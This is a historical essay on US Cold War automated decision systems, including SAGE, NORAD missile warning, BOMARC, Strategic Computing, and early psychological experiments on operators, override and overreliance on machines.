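# Concerns about automated decision systems in Cold War defense research

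## The programs, their purposes and the records they left

From the early 1950s to the early 1990s, the United States Department of Defense paid for automated decision systems, which are computer systems that classify, recommend or act where a person would otherwise have decided. Some tracked Soviet bombers and steered fighter aircraft toward them. Others reported missile attacks or were supposed to shoot down warheads in flight, and near the end of this period a few gave tactical advice to pilots and naval staffs. Engineers, operators, investigators and outside critics left a long written record of their worries that these systems would fail, that nobody could stop a wrong decision in time, and that people would trust the systems too much.

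### Why the armed services wanted computers

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and it had aircraft that could reach American cities over the Arctic. The United States had radars left over from the Second World War, telephone lines, and people plotting by hand to defend against them. *The Air Force Command and Control System, 1950-1966* (Sturm, 1967), an official service history, describes a Pentagon war room in 1952 where staff marked exercise reports in grease pencil on a plexiglass map. The information was at least several hours old, though one officer thought the map gave an up-to-date picture of the air battle.

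Civilian volunteers in the Ground Observer Corps watched for low-flying aircraft, but there were too few of them. At the end of 1953 the corps was operating 3,500 of its 16,000 planned posts, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the Pentagon. In July of that year the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the nuclear bombers, had sent 94 bombers against the defenses at night and in bad weather, and the exercise exposed serious gaps.

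A radar cannot detect aircraft below its horizon, so a low-flying aircraft can pass undetected between widely spaced radars. In 1950 a committee under the MIT physicist George Valley worked out that a Soviet bomber could cross the polar region at high altitude and fly low for only about a tenth of the trip, losing little range. The remedy was to place a large number of radars close together. The case for a computer was that all their reports had to be merged into one picture while the aircraft were still in the air. According to Lincoln Laboratory's own history of the project, the computer manufacturers Valley telephoned about this dismissed him as a crackpot.

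The chain of Arctic radars that President Eisenhower approved in 1954 was expected to give about two hours' notice of a bomber attack. Intercontinental missiles, which appeared in 1957, take only about 30 minutes to arrive, and the usable warning is shorter because a sensor has to detect the missile first. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, puts the warning at about 15 minutes from the first missile-warning radars and 25 to 30 minutes from the infrared satellites that followed, but only three to seven minutes for missiles from submarines off the coast. In the late 1940s SAC had planned on taking 45 days to go to war, but by the start of the 1960s it had 15 minutes, according to Wainstein and colleagues.

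In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration wanted alternatives to a single all-out strike. To choose among them, it needed the warning system not only to detect an attack quickly but also to show how large it was and where it was heading. Wainstein and colleagues doubted that the technology of the time could do this unless the enemy deliberately spared the command posts.

### The programs

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the Air Force's system for defending against bombers. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951, at the Air Force's request, to design it, and IBM built the computers. Each of its 24 direction centers received radar reports over telephone lines, converted them into aircraft tracks, displayed the tracks at more than 100 operator stations, and sent steering instructions to interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. The first center began operating in July 1958,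 and the full system was in place by 1963. The Air Force replaced it in the 1980s. Sturm reports that SAGE became known as "a dubious investment" in strictly operational terms. Budget cuts had left its few centers vulnerable even to bombers, and the missile threat emerged just as the system came into service. Sturm also writes that the Air Force and the young American computer industry learned from SAGE how to build such systems.

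The missile warning network also provided early warning, using satellites, radars, computers and command posts to detect and report an attack. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD, later the North American Aerospace Defense Command), which the United States and Canada created in September 1957, ran the network from Colorado. Its missile radars came into use in the early 1960s and its infrared satellites in 1971, and from 1972 NORAD linked the sensors through computers inside Cheyenne Mountain. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe four command posts that received the warnings: NORAD itself, SAC, the Pentagon's command center and its alternate in Maryland. They call "dual phenomenology" a critical design feature. This rule requires an attack to show on two kinds of sensor that use different physics, here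 infrared and radar. It guards against a false warning, a report of attack when there is none, whether the cause is a misread physical event or a fault inside the system. NORAD's computers produced several false warnings in 1979 and 1980. Such errors matter most to a country that is prepared to launch on warning, that is, to fire its own missiles on the evidence of sensors before any enemy warhead has exploded.

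Anti-missile projects would have given computers a larger role, because the computers would have had to direct weapons. President Nixon announced the Army's Safeguard system in 1969, chiefly to protect missile silos. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited such defenses in 1972, and Safeguard's one completed site, in North Dakota, ran only briefly in the mid-1970s. President Reagan revived the idea on a much larger scale in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). This Defense Department research program aimed to stop a mass attack with weapons on the ground and in space. Both projects depended on battle management, the software that tracks threats, assigns weapons and coordinates the fight.

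Strategic Computing (1983-1993) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the main history of the program, puts the extra spending at $1 billion. The program aimed to produce "machine intelligence" and demonstrate it in three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and battle management for an aircraft carrier group. Much of this work relied on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from written rules based on human specialists' knowledge.

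DARPA's stated reason for the program was the rigidity of existing computers. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched the program, gives the example of a radar built to follow aircraft automatically through any maneuver. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the field. Engineers call such a system brittle because it performs well on foreseen cases but fails abruptly on unforeseen ones. DARPA believed that more intelligent machines would solve this problem. *Strategic Computing* also acknowledges that events in missile defense would move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely, even though the factors bearing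 on each decision would be complex and unpredictable.

### Three questions and the terms for them

Arguments about these systems tend to run three questions together. Does the system work? Can a person overrule it? Will that person do so?

Whether a SAGE computer mistakes an airliner for a hostile bomber depends on the radars, programs and data. If it does, the officer at the console can call off the interceptor only if his controls, his authority and the time left allow it. Whether he does so depends on what he believes about the machine, which depends on his training and on how often it has been wrong before. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others and may make another worse. For example, an operator who has watched a system get a thousand tracks right has less reason to check the next one carefully.

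Writing about the false warnings of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the electronic errors. That describes the outcome fairly, but it counts a machine failure and a human success as a single success. Readers cannot learn from it how often the computers failed, or whether the same officers would have been as skeptical during a crisis.

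Discussions of overruling usually distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the system can take it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop it. SAC's bombers had a human in the loop. On warning, they would fly to holding points and wait there for an attack order that only the president could release. A missile defense of the sort DARPA foresaw could hardly have allowed more human control than a person on the loop.

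Neither arrangement guarantees an override, which here means a person's practical ability to reject or stop what the system proposes or does. Hart and Goldwater found that until the summer of 1980, NORAD's command post had no display of what its own computers were sending to the other command posts. Its officers could not see a bad message go out, even though they had full authority over those messages.

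Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s, so earlier documents call it overreliance, undue confidence or complacency, but these words can also mean other things. When the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman complained in 1979 of "complacency" about false alerts, he meant that officials were taking the alerts too lightly, not that operators believed their screens.

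AI alignment, a modern field that can be compared with this history, is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and to keep those systems correctable. Researchers in one branch, scalable oversight, look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. These systems mostly learn their behavior from data, whereas programmers wrote the rules of the SAGE and NORAD systems by hand.

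### What survives, and who wrote it

Official historians wrote much of what is now available about the early programs. They had access to classified files and worked for the organizations they described. Schaffel, who wrote a long study of North American air defense, was a serving Air Force captain. Some were still critical. Wainstein and colleagues told the Secretary of Defense that no amount of spending ever seemed to make the command system more certain to work after a nuclear attack. Sturm is blunt about SAGE, though he sympathizes with Air Force staff officers who felt that SAGE and SAC had left their own command post short of money.

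The builders' accounts are good on dates and machinery but more favorable in their judgments of the programs. They are also less independent of one another than they seem. The opening of MITRE's *The SAGE Story* matches a passage in Lincoln Laboratory's history almost word for word, including the claim that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project. MITRE began in 1958 as a spin-off from Lincoln Laboratory, so the two accounts count as one source for that claim.

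Plans and budget papers have a different slant, because their authors wanted money. Roland and Shiman once offered a document as evidence to their advisory board, which included people from the program. The members replied that its authors had tailored it for Congress. When asked, they could not name any document from the program that a historian could take at face value. Investigators had less reason to promote the programs, but they usually depended on the investigated organization for their facts. When a ship or a missile battery fired on the wrong target, the service concerned often led the inquiry itself. The record also includes laboratory reports on operators, many of them paid for by the armed services, and the memories of participants, some of whom spoke only decades later.

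Secrecy limited what outsiders could know and when. The Institute for Defense Analyses finished its study in 1975, and the government released it in 1992 after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The study covered the Soviet side in a separate volume because that material drew on special intelligence. Hart and Goldwater wrote a classified report and a public one. The public version gives the flight time of a land-based missile but says only that a submarine missile's "could be short". In 2012 the National Security Archive, a private research group that requests and publishes such files, was still appealing heavy redactions in the Defense Secretary's memos to President Carter. One of those memos disclosed a May 1980 false alert that the public had never heard of.

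Hart and Goldwater learned that NORAD kept no records of false data from computer or communications faults before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only estimate that such faults produced false data two or three times a year, and nobody can calculate a failure rate for the earlier decades from that estimate. DARPA lost records when it moved offices in the early 1990s. Its computing staff ignored repeated reminders to pack, and most of a roomful of boxed files was thrown away.

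DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but never gave them full access. One office director wanted the story told mainly through interviews with himself and his colleagues. His successor decided to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians found better papers in former employees' garages and attics than in the agency's files, and they put the most trust in claims supported by both a document and an interview. Their history is strong on people and management. In "Computer technology," his review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic pointed out that it does not cover the technologies themselves in much depth, so information on how the software behaved has to come from the technical reports.

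The record has another gap that declassification would not fill. In *Arguments that Count*, a history of the missile defense debate, Slayton argues that the government's leading science advisers of the 1950s knew missile defense would need fast computers but had no way to analyze the risks of computing. Most were physicists, so they assessed the radars and missiles, which they could analyze using physics. Authoritative analysis of complex software, and of the chance that it would fail catastrophically, came only decades later, once computing had become a science of its own. If the early advisory papers contain little about software, that is weak evidence that the software was safe.

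## Engineering analyses and design papers from SAGE

Unlike the government's science advisers, the engineers who built SAGE could examine its parts one at a time, and some recorded their findings. Their design papers explain which jobs they gave to the computer and which to the operators. Most accounts of how the system could go wrong came later, and the most detailed is by an engineer writing about thirty years afterwards.

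### One intercept from radar to rocket

Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *Sage*, a conference paper of December 1957 that visitors to the centers received as a handout, described the design. An Air Force publicity film showed an attack from the operators' side. Its narration appears in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the transcript of a lecture by two SAGE veterans and a historian. Together the paper and the film give this sequence:

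1. Radars detect an aircraft and send its position to the direction center over telephone lines. The computer converts reports from different radars to one set of map coordinates and joins them into a track with a position and a speed. No operator has to approve any of this.
2. Operators in the air surveillance room watch the tracks and pass any unidentified one to the identification room.
3. Operators there decide whether the aircraft is hostile. The computer helps them by storing the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft.
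4. An alarm sounds in the weapons room. Two senior officers judge the threat and give the track to a weapons director, who decides what to send against it and hands the job to an intercept director.
5. The computer calculates where the interceptor should meet the bomber and sends it directions. The intercept director supervises from a console.
6. The fighters lock on to the bomber and fire their rockets. The computer guides them home.

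SAGE required a human decision to identify an aircraft or commit a weapon, while guidance ran automatically under human supervision. Everett and colleagues thought people recognized certain patterns faster than any computer of the day. They thought SAGE needed people most for tactical judgments.

The operators made those judgments from a picture that the computer had already filtered. Everett and colleagues considered the filtering a major advantage, since each operator could see only what his job required. An officer deciding whether to commit a weapon therefore depended on the tracking program for nearly everything he knew about the target. The computer could also reject an operator's action, and a small display tube on the console could show him why.

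At the 1998 lecture, someone asked whether SAGE could launch a weapon without human intervention. Les Earnest, who had worked on connecting weapons to the system, answered that a launch always required two levels of operator. The historian Paul Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launching. If he is right, requiring human approval was a choice that could later have been reversed.

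### The automation dispute of 1951-53

The Air Force picked this design over a less automated one. McMullen describes both proposals in *The Birth of SAGE*, an official Air Defense Command history. MIT's proposal grew out of Project Charles, a 1951 study whose participants expected high-speed digital computers to have an important place in air defense. The University of Michigan's proposal, the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS), adapted a British display system that gave human controllers more information electronically and left much of the older way of working in place.

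Some of the arguments were about automation itself. Project Charles objected that the British techniques were six or seven years old and could serve only a single radar or a close group of radars. Michigan's answer was to send the data electronically from place to place. General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of the Air Defense Command, preferred Michigan's system, ADIS, because he wanted something working by 1955 and thought MIT's was too far in the future. He wanted to redirect the MIT work to ballistic missile defense. ADIS also spread control over about 25 direction centers, while MIT's plan at the time concentrated it in fewer than ten control centers.

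Chidlaw was right to doubt the schedule. Project Charles had predicted that an automated system could cover one area by the end of 1956, and the first SAGE center opened a year and a half after that. But nobody built ADIS, so no one can know whether it would have met its own date.

The more vocal dispute was over money. In the summer of 1952, a group of about thirty scientists estimated that existing and planned defenses would shoot down at best 20 percent of attacking bombers. They thought a concentrated effort costing several billion dollars could raise this to 60 or 70 percent. One Air Force general complained about spending "billions on defense gadgetry" at the expense of the bomber force. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defense that stopped 25 percent was already highly capable. He said the Germans had lost only six to eight percent of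 their bombers in the Battle of Britain.

Vandenberg's comparison applies to a long campaign, in which an air force has to send the same crews back repeatedly. Edwards pointed out in 1998 that in a nuclear war, half a dozen aircraft getting through would be a catastrophe. This weakens the scientists' argument as well as Vandenberg's, because a defense that stopped 70 of 100 bombers would still let 30 through.

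The Air Force chose a design before the government approved the funding. In May 1953 the general in charge of Air Force research told Chidlaw that the service had chosen MIT's system "for reasons which will not be enumerated here", and it withdrew all support from Michigan's. In October the National Security Council approved automated data handling as part of a five-year, $20 billion program. News of a Soviet thermonuclear test in August had apparently ended opposition to the program, though the test had no bearing on which design was better.

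McMullen records no objection in those years that operators might trust the computer too much. The closest thing to an argument about override came from the Army in 1955, when the Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to individual anti-aircraft batteries. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen objected that this would leave the batteries with no control of their own weapons if an enemy jammed SAGE's radars or cut its communications, and he called the system "dangerously sensitive" to both.

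Mickelsen also had a rival Army control system to protect. On the other side, interceptor crews believed that Army gunners shot at anything in the air. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE control of all the weapons but let the Army keep its equipment, which would relay SAGE's commands to the batteries.

### Duplicate computers

Everett and colleagues wrote that if the computer stopped, the whole sector would be without air defense. Each center therefore had two complete computers. One ran the air battle while the other stood by or underwent maintenance. Several times a minute the active machine copied changes in the air picture to a magnetic drum that both could read, so the standby could take over within seconds. The designers generally did not duplicate consoles or the equipment for individual telephone lines, because if one of those failed, the center would lose only some of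 its data.

MIT first suggested putting three computers in separate places in each sector, any of which could run the whole battle. The Air Defense Command thought this would take too many people and communication lines. A pair of computers in one building cost $11.8 million, against $6.3 million for a single machine. The pair protected a center against burned-out vacuum tubes, but one bomb could destroy both computers.

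The builders were proud of how seldom the computers stopped. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs 1986), a memoir by one of the design's managers, puts downtime at about four hours a year, excluding failures of power and air conditioning. Edwards gives a range of one to ten hours. James Wong, who led programming teams, had heard that the system was 98 percent reliable, which would allow 175 hours of failure a year if it means the share of time in operation. None of them explains how the figures were calculated, and all three figures concern whether the computers were running, not whether their output was correct.

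Everett and colleagues wrote that most operations were "self-correcting for all but a few improbable errors". The computer repeated all its calculations at least once a minute, and many of them every few seconds, so new radar data would soon replace a wrong position. But a weapon may carry out a mistaken command to fire before a correction can arrive.

### Two faults in the BOMARC missile

BOMARC was an unmanned interceptor that could carry a nuclear warhead. It stood in a shelter, and SAGE sent its launch command by telephone line. When the command arrived, the launch equipment rolled back the roof and raised the missile upright. If a complete set of guidance commands had arrived in the meantime, the missile took off. *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (Earnest, 1989), a post to an online forum about computer hazards, describes two faults that Earnest and his colleagues found while connecting BOMARC to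 SAGE.

One involved a test switch. Boeing's engineers had built a test mode that generated artificial launch commands so that technicians could check each missile's electronics. While the switch was at "test", the controls blocked the missiles from rising or launching, but the test left them all ready to launch. If someone turned the switch back to "operate" without resetting each tested missile individually, they would all immediately rise and launch. One of Earnest's colleagues noticed this during a review of how the system handled launch commands, and Boeing soon changed the design.

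The other fault was in the telephone lines. Two lines ran to each missile site by different routes, and a box at the site switched to the second when the first went bad. If both were bad, the box stayed connected to the second line. The box's amplifiers then picked up noise on the line and turned it into a stream of random bits. Earnest's group calculated that such a stream would take, on average, a little over two minutes to produce something that looked like a "fire" command for one of the missiles.

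At any given point in a random stream, a fixed pattern of $n$ bits has one chance in $2^n$ of appearing, so if bits arrive at $r$ per second, the average wait is roughly $2^n / r$ seconds. The group used a Markov analysis, which tracks how much of the pattern the latest bits have matched and gives the exact average even for patterns that overlap themselves. For example, the average wait for a string of all ones to first appear is almost twice the rough estimate.

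Earnest does not give the command's length or the line's speed, and in 1998 he could not recall the speeds. Other SAGE lines carried 1,300 bits a second. Assuming the same speed here, a 17-bit pattern would take about 101 seconds to appear (131,072 divided by 1,300) and an 18-bit pattern about 202 seconds, so Earnest's figure falls between the two. At half that speed, the pattern would be only one bit shorter for the same wait. The number of missiles also matters, since a command for any one of them would be enough. If a site had 16 missiles, each with its own code, the codes could be four bits longer for the same wait.

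The false command would raise a missile but almost never launch it. To take off, the missile also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a limited time, and without them it aborted automatically. If, for illustration, noise had one chance in a thousand of supplying each of these in time, the chances would multiply to one in a billion for all three, for each raised missile. This protection would not have helped with the test switch, because the test equipment had supplied the launch commands itself.

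Earnest does not give his own probabilities. At the time, he was responsible for convincing a government board that BOMARC could safely carry nuclear warheads, and the board eventually agreed.

Earnest called his report "Inadvertent erection of the IM-99A", using the BOMARC missile's official name. A couple of weeks after it came out, both telephone lines failed at a BOMARC site in Maryland, near Washington. A missile rose, started its launch sequence and aborted, which badly frightened the site's staff. The Air Force had Earnest chair a committee from MIT and AT&T to fix the problem. The remedy was to disconnect the equipment when both lines were bad.

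This is good evidence of how the system could fail, since the group had worked out the mechanism before the accident happened, but poor evidence of how often it would. With an average wait of two minutes, a ten-minute failure of both lines would raise a missile about 99 times in 100, and a one-minute failure about 40 times in 100. Missiles would therefore rise about as often as both lines went dead for several minutes, but Earnest doesn't say how often that happened. His calculation also treats noise as a series of fair coin tosses, but hum or clicks on a real telephone line may not behave that way. His 1989 and 1998 accounts of the Maryland event agree closely, but both rely on one man's memory decades after it happened.

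The early test program would not have filled the gap. According to IBM's 1959 introductory manual for the SAGE computers, the engineers running the 1953 trials on Cape Cod looked for obvious problems and did not try to collect complete statistics. The 1954 trials did measure capacity and accuracy, but BOMARC did not join the system until years later.

### Whether SAGE would have worked in a war

In 1990 Earnest made a much broader charge, that SAGE would have worked only in peacetime. He argued that Soviet bombers would have jammed the radars, and that the tracking programs would have failed without good ranges and directions. The Pentagon had put the computers in concrete buildings above ground because it would not pay for the underground sites MIT recommended. Worse, he said, the Air Defense Command had placed many centers on Strategic Air Command bases because they had the best officers'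 clubs, even though any Soviet attack would hit those bases first.

Jacobs's memoir, written before Earnest's posts, has a chapter on jamming that partly answers them. A jammed radar shows a solid line toward the jamming aircraft but not its distance. Lines from two radars in different places cross at the aircraft's position. SAGE's designers planned to use these crossings to send interceptors after the jammers. They also gave radars overlapping coverage and circuits that separated fast aircraft from drifting strips of metal foil.

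The crossing method fails against a large raid. With ten jammers, two radars each produce ten lines. These lines can cross in as many as 100 places, but only ten of the crossings are aircraft. Jacobs describes several attempts to remove the false crossings. The engineers tested one system that the Air Force never deployed, and judged another very powerful but too expensive. A program to spread the radars across many frequencies, which would have forced a bomber to carry several jammers, remained unfinished.

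In early trials with American B-47 bombers, the jamming seemed fairly harmless. The engineers eventually realized that this result was misleading because the aircraft's antenna was sending most of its energy toward the ground.

Earnest recalled that in his first week he asked a colleague what SAGE did when an enemy jammed it, and the colleague replied, "we shut down". Jacobs shows that the designers took the problem more seriously than that reply suggests, but not that they solved it. Neither man says how many aircraft SAGE could track under heavy jamming. Mickelsen's 1955 warning at least shows that the criticism was not made only in hindsight.

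McMullen supports what Earnest says about the buildings. In November 1958 the Air Defense Command itself proposed new underground centers, by then mainly because of Soviet missiles. McMullen's lists also put most of the planned centers on air bases, but the story about the officers' clubs depends on Earnest's account.

Earnest had left military computing disillusioned and was writing to attack later command systems that he thought repeated SAGE's mistakes. He also tells a story that should make readers careful with the program's official studies. The Air Force asked his group to assess the F-109, a proposed interceptor with its own long-range radar that did not need SAGE's guidance. The group concluded that such aircraft, if dispersed among many airfields, could keep fighting after an attack destroyed SAGE. According to Earnest, the Air Force had expected SAGE's designers to oppose the aircraft.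 It had a colonel write a rebuttal and insisted that everyone who requested the report also receive the rebuttal.

### Licklider's alternative to the semi-automatic system

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider worked on the human side of SAGE at Lincoln Laboratory and came away wanting a different relationship between operators and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers should think through problems together as events unfold. He acknowledged in a footnote that the Air Force's office of scientific research had paid for most of the background work.

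He mentioned SAGE as a system that already suggested courses of action to people, but he was critical of large "semi-automatic" control systems. He wrote that their designers had set out to automate everything and fallen short, so the operators mainly did what the machine could not and were "there more to help than to be helped". Everett and colleagues had described much the same arrangement more favorably, as leaving to people the tasks that people did better.

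Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the clerical work in between. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs.

Licklider also left very unlikely situations to people, because the chance that at least one would occur was often too high to ignore. For example, a thousand independent situations, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, give nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one will happen. Licklider wrote that a computer would simply halt in a case its programmers had not foreseen, until somebody extended the program. The BOMARC equipment was more dangerous because, when both lines failed, it kept running and processed noise as orders.

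Judging results takes time, and Licklider warned that a military commander could not count on having more than ten minutes for a critical decision. He hoped that faster communication, including computers that understood speech, would make those minutes more useful, but he did not explain how a commander could check a computer's suggestion in the time available. He also conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking one day, and he guessed that the partnership between people and computers might last 15 years, or 10, or 500 until then.

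In 1963, as head of a new Pentagon computing office, Licklider could pay for work of this kind. According to Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, he funded Douglas Engelbart's research on how people and machines interact, but puzzled Engelbart by asking him to do it on a computer that many users shared.

In his 1960 paper, Licklider reported that, in repeated laboratory experiments, teams that coordinated informally around one large display had important advantages over teams at separate consoles that relied on a computer to coordinate them. The SAGE control rooms used separate consoles. Licklider did not name the experiments, though RAND had been studying air defense crews in its own laboratory since the early 1950s.

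## Experiments on operators and machine advice

Psychologists were studying radar operators before SAGE was conceived. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an operator could search for submarines before his attention slipped. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report its rare double steps. In a two-hour session, the men missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

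Later writers sometimes stated the result more strongly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". Mackworth's men got worse at detecting signals but still caught most of them. However, his pointer took a double step every few minutes, while an officer watching for a missile attack may serve for years without seeing one.

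In 1951 a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote a report on air traffic control for a joint civil and military board. According to its list of what people and machines each do better, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding fast, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once. The list was based on expert opinion rather than experiments, but engineers used it for decades to decide which jobs to automate, and the designers of SAGE divided the work in much the same way. Bainbridge objected that the list treats each job separately and leaves out how the person and the computer will work together, and how the person will stay skilled at a job he seldom does.

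### RAND's simulated air defense center

RAND, the Air Force's research contractor in Santa Monica, set up its Systems Research Laboratory in May 1951. Its early staff were three psychologists and the mathematician Allen Newell. According to Marzocco's internal history, *The Story of SDD* (1956), they built a fairly complete physical model of the air defense center at Tacoma, Washington, and partial models of three early warning stations. IBM machines computed imaginary air traffic and printed it out for display on mock radar screens.

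Twenty-eight college students ran the center from February to June 1952 in an experiment called Casey. Its main purpose was to study how a complex organization behaves, but innovations during the training phase seemed to produce outstanding performance. In early 1953 an Air Force crew ran the center in the Cowboy experiment. The crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the experimenters periodically made the problems harder, and by the end it could handle traffic that it could not have handled without the practice.

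The Air Defense Command saw that this could be used for training and formed a study group with RAND within weeks of the briefing. The group proposed combining a realistic simulation, practice for the whole team, and immediate feedback to the whole team. In August 1953 RAND accepted a $1.2 million contract to try the program in the air division covering southern California. The laboratory ran two more crews in 1954, Cobra largely to instruct RAND's new staff and Cogwheel largely to teach the division's officers how the training worked.

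The field trial that began in August 1954 showed that the simulation equipment was unsuitable unless RAND changed it. The Air Force nevertheless approved expansion to about 150 sites in October, and the equipment passed a second trial in August 1955. By the fall of 1956, the staff had grown from fewer than six to more than 800, many of whom were now writing programs for SAGE. The group soon left RAND to become the System Development Corporation.

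The experiments are good evidence that crews improved a great deal with practice, but weaker evidence about the cause. Practice, feedback and the difficulty of the problems all increased together, and Marzocco mentions no comparison crew that practiced without the feedback. According to *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's account of the project, the experimenters also had to intervene constantly in the system they were observing to run the simulation. Their 1959 paper, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, concludes more broadly that a complex system performs well when its managers use people's ability to learn and leave them room to adapt.

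These experiments did not measure trust in a machine's advice, because the crews received no such advice. The Tacoma center was manual, and the computing machines only generated the simulated aircraft.

### Automatic defense and automatic judgment

A few years later, researchers at the University of Illinois tested an automatic air defense system called Cornfield, in a project funded jointly by the Army, Navy and Air Force. Its computers ranked threats, assigned interceptors and steered them. A 1958 experiment varied how much people could intervene. Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960), in *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System*, report that Cornfield had generally performed very well whether or not anyone intervened. They then removed people entirely for nearly three hundred runs.

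The experiments varied the number of attackers (22, 29 or 37), the number of interceptors (three to six) and where the interceptors waited. With three interceptors, the system shot down 68 percent of the lightest raid and 57 percent of the heaviest. With six, those figures rose to 91 and 85 percent. Keeping one of three interceptors in reserve over the defended area cut the average number of penetrations from 2.8 to 0.6. With six interceptors, there were no penetrations with or without a reserve.

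These conditions were easy for a computer. Every target gave a strong signal without background noise, and an interceptor that came within five miles of its target counted as having destroyed it. The program never had to decide whether an aircraft was an airliner, so a person had little chance to catch the kind of mistake that most worried people about SAGE. Sinaiko and Shpiner also found that four runs gave much the same averages as ten, but warned against assuming the same for human operators, who learn and get bored or tired.

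In the 1960s the Air Force paid Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, to study a harder job for machines, judging whether a war was about to start. Edwards thought people were bad at this because they were too cautious (*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, 1966). In one study he cites, the experimenters filled bags with either 60 percent blue and 40 percent red poker chips or the reverse, picked a bag at random and drew chips from it. When they had drawn 25 more blue chips than red, the chance that the bag was mostly blue was above 99.99 percent, but people put it at 80 to 90 percent.

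Edwards proposed to split the work. People would judge each report separately, estimating how many times likelier it was if an attack was coming than if it was not. The computer would combine the estimates using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

$$\Omega_n = L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_n \times \Omega_0$$

Here $\Omega_0$ is the odds of attack before the reports, $\Omega_n$ is the odds afterwards, and each $L$ is a person's estimate of how many times likelier one report is if there is an attack than if there isn't. Suppose the odds start at one to 1,000 and three reports come in, each 20 times likelier under attack. The odds of attack become eight to one, a probability of 89 percent.

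The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given whether there is an attack. If a single fault produced all three, they count as roughly one report, and the probability is about 2 percent. Edwards knew about this problem but expected that designers could often ignore it, especially with data from technical sensors such as missile-warning radars. That expectation seems much too relaxed for a warning network, where one fault in shared equipment can generate many agreeing reports.

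Edwards tested his system in an invented world of 1975, in which people played Pentagon duty operators weighing five kinds of war against continued peace. He concluded that it was at least twice as efficient as the best of three alternatives. It was also four times as efficient as one representing current practice, according to the report's abstract, or five times according to its introduction.

Nobody could calculate the correct probability of war from the invented reports, so Edwards considered a system most efficient if it reached the commonly agreed diagnosis on the least information, provided it could revise that diagnosis as easily as the others. This is a reasonable way to compare how quickly systems reach a diagnosis, but a poor way to find out how often they would give false warnings of war. Edwards gave his commander a veto over absurd conclusions but hoped he would seldom, if ever,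 use it.

The same project also came close to the later idea of automation bias. Edwards worried that the people judging new reports might follow the trend of the computer's current estimate instead of weighing the new evidence. He ran an experiment in which only some of them could see the estimate, and concluded that showing it might be undesirable. He proposed hiding the display to break this feedback loop between human judgment and machine output.

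### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's objection

By the 1970s engineers wanted finer distinctions than manual and automatic. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT proposed ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles for the Office of Naval Research. The table lists these levels in the form later writers usually quote, using the example of sending an interceptor.

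| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An officer picks from a hand-drawn plot |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every interceptor in range |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a single aircraft |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends the aircraft when the officer presses a key |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It sends the aircraft after 20 seconds |
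| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It sends the aircraft and displays the order |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The officer has to request the order |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it determines that it should | Some orders never reach his screen |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | He has no part in it |

Level 5 has a human in the loop, and level 6 has a human on the loop. The scale makes it easier to see that a designer can move from one to the other by changing what happens when the officer does nothing. But it describes only the formal arrangement, so it doesn't show when an officer at level 5 approves every suggestion, which gives the same results as a computer acting alone at level 10.

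Bainbridge, who worked at University College London, explained why an officer might struggle to take over from an automated system. Her paper argues from other people's studies rather than a new experiment, and its examples come mainly from chemical plants and power stations. She wrote that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also take over when the automatic system fails. This requires above-average skill because something unusual is probably wrong, but the operator's skill has faded from lack of use and is likely to be below average.

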